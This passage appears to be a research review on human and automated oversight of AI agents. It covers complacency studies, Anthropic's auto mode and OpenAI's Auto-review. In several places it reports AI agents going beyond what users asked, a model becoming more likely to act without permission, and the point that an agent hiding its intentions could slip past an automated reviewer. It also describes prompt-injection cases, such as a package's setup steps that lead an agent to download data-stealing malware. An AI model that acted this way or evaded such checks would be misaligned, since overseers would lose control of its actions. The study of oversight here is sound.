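A reviewer can also decide how thoroughly to check. In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking has the same chance of revealing an error that is still there. The reviewer should stop when a remaining error is so unlikely that another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes when missed, the reviewer should stop once the chance that an error remains falls to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

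The error rate at which a reviewer should stop checking does not depend on how good the draft was to begin with. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and if 2% do, about four minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished documents still contain an error. A better AI system makes the work "faster, not cleaner", as Lijo puts it, until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Under these assumptions, people spend less time on each draft as AI systems become more capable, even though they are checking exactly as much as they should.

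The result depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks a system is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. This figure assumes the true error rate is high enough that some checking would still seem worthwhile to that reviewer. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake loses only about seven minutes, so trusting a system too little is safer than trusting it too much.

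Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none before. The experiment does not show that people would respond the same way.

### Rare errors, shared errors and other people's losses

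For rare disasters, nobody knows *p* well enough to use the inequality with confidence. Suppose an error would cost $100 million and a reviewer would catch it 60% of the time. If the error occurs once in 100,000 actions, a check is worth $600. If it occurs once in ten million, a check is worth $6, which is less than the cost of a $10 review. In either case, a system could easily complete 10,000 actions without the error.

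An owner who wants to stop checking a system's work first has to audit a lot of it. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level *q* takes about 3/*q* audits in a row without an error. That means 352 error-free drafts for Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, and about 300,000 error-free actions for a threshold of one in 100,000. An auditor who misses errors would make the error rate look lower than it is.

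The audit calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one AI model may share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 copies each take one action a day, with an error rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, about ten go wrong each day. If they always fail together, all 1,000 go wrong on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but a company that could absorb ten errors a day might not survive 1,000 at once. On a day without failures, auditing 352 copies would provide little more evidence than auditing one. On a day when they all fail, even a small sample would probably reveal the problem, so a few checks every day are more useful than many on one day.

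Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. The reviewer might catch 40% of errors in a test but far fewer of those made by an agent built on the same model. They also expect human checks to become more expensive if automation removes the junior work through which people learn to judge a result.

Finally, a firm that saves *c* by skipping a check may not bear all of *L*. If it pays only a share *s* of the loss, it compares *p × d × s × L* with *c*. In the original example, a $10 check prevents $30 of losses. A firm that pays a fifth of the damage gains only $6 from the check, so it drops it. The firm saves $4 per action, and everyone else loses $24. Catalini and colleagues argue that compulsory insurance, like liability, would make firms willing to spend more on checking.

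A similar test is about to begin in the food-benefit programme, SNAP. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, so states had less to gain from preventing mistakes. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars a year for some states. More reviews can now be worth their cost to a state even if its caseworkers make no more errors than before. But according to Chohlas-Wood, some states have considered avoiding the new costs by restricting who can get benefits or leaving the programme.

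## Do people keep checking as automation improves?

A person who is required to check every action an AI system takes may still not pay attention. Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator watched them, ready to take over.

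Bainbridge observed that companies install automatic controls because they do the job better than the operator, and then give the operator the "impossible task" of checking that the controls are working. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and decides faster, the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the same judgement is a poor standard for checking them.

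Attention is a problem even when operators know what to look for. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. One traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

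Operators who seldom intervene also get out of practice and lose track of what the plant is doing. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic controls doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

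### Steady reliability and competing tasks

Bainbridge's argument implies that checking gets harder as machines improve, but doesn't show how much harder. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

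The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed either low or high throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine had varying reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, however, people caught the missed ones very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

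The experiment compared predictable automation with unpredictable automation rather than good with bad, since some of the predictable automation was always poor. Complacency also depended on having other work to do. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit, so they don't show that a person with a single task could stay alert for a whole shift.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on results like these in a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*. In their account, complacency arises mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention and it shifts away from the automated one. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They linked it to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output over other evidence. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did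 not flag it.

Competing tasks are not the only cause of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, notes that researchers have also found it in people with a single task, perhaps because the machine's output was hard to verify. The paper describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

### When the machine chooses the action

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched.

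| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, including what the automation is doing. The correlations show how consistently the more automated system scored higher or lower, not by how much. A correlation of +1 would mean that it always scored higher, and −1 that it always scored lower. If there were no ties, +0.51 would mean that it did better in about three out of four comparisons, and −0.34 that it did worse in about two out of three.

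Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. More automation helps more when it works and does more harm when it fails, especially the first time, when nobody expects it.

The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure rests on four experiments at most, because at least two of the six did not measure performance after a breakdown. A likely explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which they need when they have to take over.

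Wickens describes an experiment in which people practised for several hours with a simulated robotic arm. In one condition, a line on the screen showed the best path and they steered along it. In another, an autopilot followed the line for them. The autopilot was faster and more accurate for six trials. In the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. People with the autopilot coped worst, while those who steered along the line did little worse than people with no automation.

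Both groups received the same wrong line after the same run of correct ones, so reliability does not explain why the autopilot users did worse. The groups differed in how much of the task the machine performed. This result supports keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But an AI system can become more capable without doing more of the task, and the meta-analysis did not examine how that affects people's checking.

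### Do experts avoid the effect?

In 2018 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis contained little evidence about skilled people doing complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In these, higher automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

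Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the idea themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews from nuclear power plants carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack analogy predicts. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them worse at handling failures.

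Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors pointed out in a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the software guiding the crews through their procedures never failed. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, and working software could be expected to help people deal with them. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness because it tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

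The first objection matters most for AI oversight because a reviewer who checks an agent's work has to notice when the agent is wrong, and the nuclear crews never had to do the equivalent. However, Wickens and colleagues accepted that nobody had established how far the effect extends to complex work, and they called for more studies like this one.

Research on AI advice gives a similar reason for caution about laboratory results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all four of which tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. When such studies did find automation bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers who wanted to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer, so some of what looks like excessive trust may be that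 they had no reason to check.

### Looking away from the road

Partly automated driving (Level 2 on SAE International's scale) puts ordinary people in the position of Bainbridge's operators, because they must still watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partly automated with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

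Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Yet the studies showed no overall difference in mental workload between supervising the car and driving it. Vasta and Biondi suspect that drivers were bored and looked for something else to do.

The evidence that drivers took up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The average increase across eight studies was about 0.28 standard deviations. It was large in simulators, but there was no clear increase on real roads, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. But the road studies could understate the problem, since in most of them researchers monitored the drivers or restricted phone use.

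Experience seems to make a difference. In two of the studies, only drivers who were already used to partial automation did more of these other things when it was on. This fits the idea of complacency, but drivers can look away without missing a hazard, and these results don't show how many of the car's errors drivers caught.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer, rather than the user, checks each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment comparing this reviewer with people.

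An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

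Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
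| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person would therefore have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point over the reviewer alone.

The table also shows that testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their errors had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses. This comparison rests on only six refusals, though, and more attentive people might have caught more.

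Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers, and those who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on.

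The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. In the terms of the survey of AI advice, they were experts without a personal stake. The study covered only requests to approve a single command. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted customers to use. Its account gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so the catch rates alone do not show which reviewer would be better overall.

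The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that an automated reviewer was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worried more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, had made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none had worked, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

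Willison gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests. The download is malware that steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this. A person asked to approve the download might also miss the problem, because the request would look like an ordinary setup step.

Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its results show that routine approval can be a very weak safeguard, but not how well an engineer would check a few important changes to a system they are responsible for.

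### Errors that pass the tests

Reviewing an agent's finished work is a different task from approving its commands. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

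Participants nearly always had a way to find the silent defects, since they could read the code, try their own examples or question the agent. They found and fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. People who found a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8.

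More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught half of the silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people. If the failure's effect had simply worn off, their catch rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate among people who had not yet seen a visible failure. Chance or differences between the tasks therefore probably account for part of the difference between the two groups.

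Before this experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One recalled checking a system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software worker reported paying less attention to permission requests as they became familiar, and another reported approving them with little thought when in a hurry.

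Checking less is sometimes sensible. The people that Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more closely and let low-stakes work through. But checking less is dangerous when people judge quality by an unreliable sign. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it would do. A more capable agent will pass more tests and write more convincing plans, so these shortcuts will look safer even if they miss the remaining errors.

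### What helps people notice errors

A reviewer may miss an error because the approval request does not contain the information needed to spot it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, so the user can't tell from it that the file contains the full invoices.

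*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four ways of asking for approval. Eighty volunteers, 20 per design, each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
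| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The final design quoted the user's instructions and then described the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the file to be sent contained the full invoices. It did not indicate whether this was allowed. Reviewers using this design let through fewer than half as many unsafe requests as with the short description, but they took twice as long and reported a much higher workload.

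Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was 8.3 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included zero. The summary also did not help with errors that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with either the log or the summary.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable because the people and tasks were different. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and saw only one unsafe request. Both differences should have improved the volunteers' checking, and Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary use of a good agent.

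Showing people more of an agent's work can also backfire. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and read a detailed record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

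The researchers then built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clear summary of how the agent worked can therefore reassure a reviewer without revealing a mistake in one of the steps.

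A display helps more when it gives people independent evidence to compare with the machine's advice. Wickens describes an experiment with 48 people with air traffic control experience. A program recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and after a run of good advice it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent a plane into the path of another. Only half of the participants could see the aircraft's altitudes, on an extra display that showed them from the side. These participants could see the other plane for themselves, and they coped much better with the program's first failure. They also did slightly better when the program was working.

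Another remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people who had to do this relied less on wrong AI advice. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Requiring an independent decision on every action would use up much of the time an agent saves, so this remedy is best suited to reviewing only selected actions.

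Organisations can also tell reviewers what they have missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks and then fixed nearly twice the share of silent defects in the next three, though practice may explain some of that gain. Their confidence did not become a better predictor of whether they had succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs. It also notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

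Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She did want automatic systems to "fail obviously" when they failed by accident. The silent defects in the coding experiment show why this matters, but a language model's errors often read as fluently as its correct answers, so its designers cannot easily make every failure obvious.

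Human oversight can still work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's web-browsing agent. The sites used manipulative designs, such as pages that steer visitors towards choices they don't want. Hossain and colleagues report that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

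### When the check remains but the protection falls

Every tester in Anthropic's experiment had to approve or refuse the dangerous command, so the review rate was 100%, but 86% of them approved it. Oversight can therefore continue formally after losing much of its effect. This supports a version of the behavioural claim in which people still review each action but do so less effectively, a change that counting approvals would not reveal.

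It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to better AI. None of the experiments with AI agents gave people a weaker and then a stronger version of the same system to see whether they checked less. The 1993 flight simulation did vary reliability, but its results showed that consistency mattered, and a poor system can be as consistent as a good one. A system that improves may surprise its users less often, which would encourage complacency. But if its developers update it every few weeks, it may behave less predictably than an older machine.

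Workload may also change because agents that can work alone for longer make it easier for people to do other things in the meantime. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would want to do this and come back to review the result. The 1993 experiment suggests that the people who miss failures are those with competing tasks. An employer could prevent this by having some staff only review, at least in short shifts. Designers can also improve the interface, which can help the same reviewer catch a larger share of the same model's failures.

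A lower catch rate does not always mean that more errors get through, because the system may also be making fewer errors. If reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the share of errors they miss rises from 20% to 80%, so the system would have to make only a quarter as many errors to keep the number that get through the same. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which raised the share missed from 83% to 95%. Because reviewers were already missing most errors, a system that made about an eighth fewer errors would make up for that drop.

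## What records of AI agents in use show

Usage records give the companies that sell AI agents a partial view of how much freedom people give an agent on their own projects. Experiments can't measure this, though they can measure how well people check an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), one of the most detailed accounts of such records, covers millions of interactions.

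The data come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and from Anthropic's public API, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their products. In the API data, Anthropic sees only separate *tool calls*, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the records and the researchers could not inspect them by hand.

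### Longer runs and fewer approvals

A *turn* in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

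Anthropic points out that the growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. It suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. But a better model could also cause gradual growth if people take weeks to switch to it and discover what it can do. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the same data as showing a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which would suggest that the model contributed to the growth.

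Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its turns could get shorter even if nobody supervised it more closely.

The records of approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence of how people supervise the agent.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
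| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer steps in advance but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic thinks these users switched from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary. The records fit that explanation, but they cannot show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users did not interrupt.

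Not every interruption catches an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared on 18 February had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic also released better models in the months between their tenth and 750th sessions, so the comparison mixes the effects of experience and model capability.

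Some human involvement depends on the agent asking for it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asking for approval before acting in 11%. A later model could weaken this oversight by asking less often, even if no user decides to supervise less. OpenAI found such a change in GPT-6.1 Astra, which became more likely to continue without permission.

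On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

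This difference could make oversight fall as models improve, even if people remained just as careful with any given task. If half of all tool calls were for simple tasks and half for complex ones, 77% would have human involvement at the study's rates. If a better model led people to attempt harder work, so that 80% of calls were for complex tasks, the figure would drop to 71%.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

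Anthropic concludes that its models could handle significantly more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figures and the turn lengths are not directly comparable. METR measured how long a task would take a person, while turn length is how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR also tested the model in an idealised setting where mistakes had no real consequences.

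A 50% success rate is also a low standard for leaving an agent alone. If an owner needed the agent to succeed 99% of the time, the longest task it could handle unsupervised would be much shorter, and the overhang might shrink or disappear.

Records from Anthropic's own staff are more informative because they cover both success and supervision. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with the behavioural version of the coupling claim. However, the earlier interventions may have been necessary with a weaker model, and the employees were also gaining experience.

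The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly say that AI models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell AI products and would benefit commercially if this argument persuaded customers to use those products more.

### An automated reviewer takes over approvals

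Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the mode sorts actions.

- Reading and searching files, and anything else on a list of safe tools, goes ahead without review.
- So do changes to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
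- A second model checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The second model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. When the model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

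In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily given permission to overwrite the project's history.

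Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping the checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully. By August, its experiment with 1,053 testers had suggested that few people reviewed actions that carefully, and it made auto mode the default on the 14th. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in at first. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week.

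Many users had already stopped approving each action before the default changed. In figures Anthropic published in August, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The rules were often broad enough to allow nearly anything.

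Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone cannot show how carefully people check, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of requests.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is a better clue. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, and rejecting it early can save hours. Rejections are often a matter of preference, so more of them does not necessarily mean that people catch more dangerous mistakes. But they show that users are willing to refuse an agent when a decision seems worth their attention.

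### Did the change prevent harm?

Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, checking each for harm the user had not explicitly requested. The model found serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred across all sessions. Anthropic does not say how often sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have been found in 0.063% of all manual sessions (1% × 6.3%) and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions (3% × 2.4%), and auto mode would look slightly worse.

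Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies on behalf of Anthropic. One of them, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well users review the actions.

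Anthropic chose the three companies as success stories, so they are not typical customers, but their accounts show where people still get involved. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when needed. He left one working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

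These engineers check fewer intermediate steps, but they still require approval for actions that affect other people or would be hard to reverse. This resembles the selective review that makes economic sense when some errors do much more harm than others.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings. In the default, Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. With Full Access, the sandbox blocks nothing. In Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to allow requests to leave the sandbox.

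They illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Automated reviewer approved | 713 |
| Automated reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Automated reviewer refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted a person 720 times, so people would have checked only 7.2% of its actions. The rest of the protection came from limiting what the agent could access. With Auto-review, Codex interrupted a person three times, and Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold.

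Human approvals can fall this far without any change to the agent doing the work. By April, most of the work that OpenAI's staff did with the Codex desktop app, measured by the text the models processed, was already in Auto-review mode.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that everyday low-risk actions should meet no friction and riskier ones "should stop for review". In Auto-review, though, the reviewer is usually another model. This reviewing model caught 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or transferring data without permission.

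Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review cannot protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk. They also found that more powerful models were better at recognising dangerous actions and understanding what users wanted. Better models can therefore reduce human oversight indirectly, by making an automated reviewer good enough to replace a person.

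### Agents in other industries

Coding agents are unusual because programmers can test the results and often reverse them. About half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data were for software engineering. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of work, in fields such as banking, healthcare and customer service. It is based on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of people responsible for 86 systems in use or in pilot trials.

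Most of the AI agents surveyed took few steps before a person stepped in. Of the 60 systems for which people answered this question, 68% took at most ten steps and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had their agent follow a sequence of tasks fixed in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another agent suggests repairs to computer systems, but engineers carry them out.

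Experts, operators or users evaluated the agent's output in 74% of the 31 systems with data on this. Some teams had a second model score each answer, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

The teams chose these limits deliberately, giving up some capability in exchange for control, even though they had access to good models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from leading developers, and ten named models that were then among the best available.

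*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes the restrictions as evidence for the technical version of the coupling claim. It argues that teams limit their agents because current models are not reliable enough to work alone for long. On this view, the limits would loosen as models improved. The survey partly supports this, since respondents most often named technical performance, including reliability, as their main challenge. But Pan and colleagues think teams could keep humans involved by design, because experts contribute knowledge of their field and many results are hard to verify automatically.

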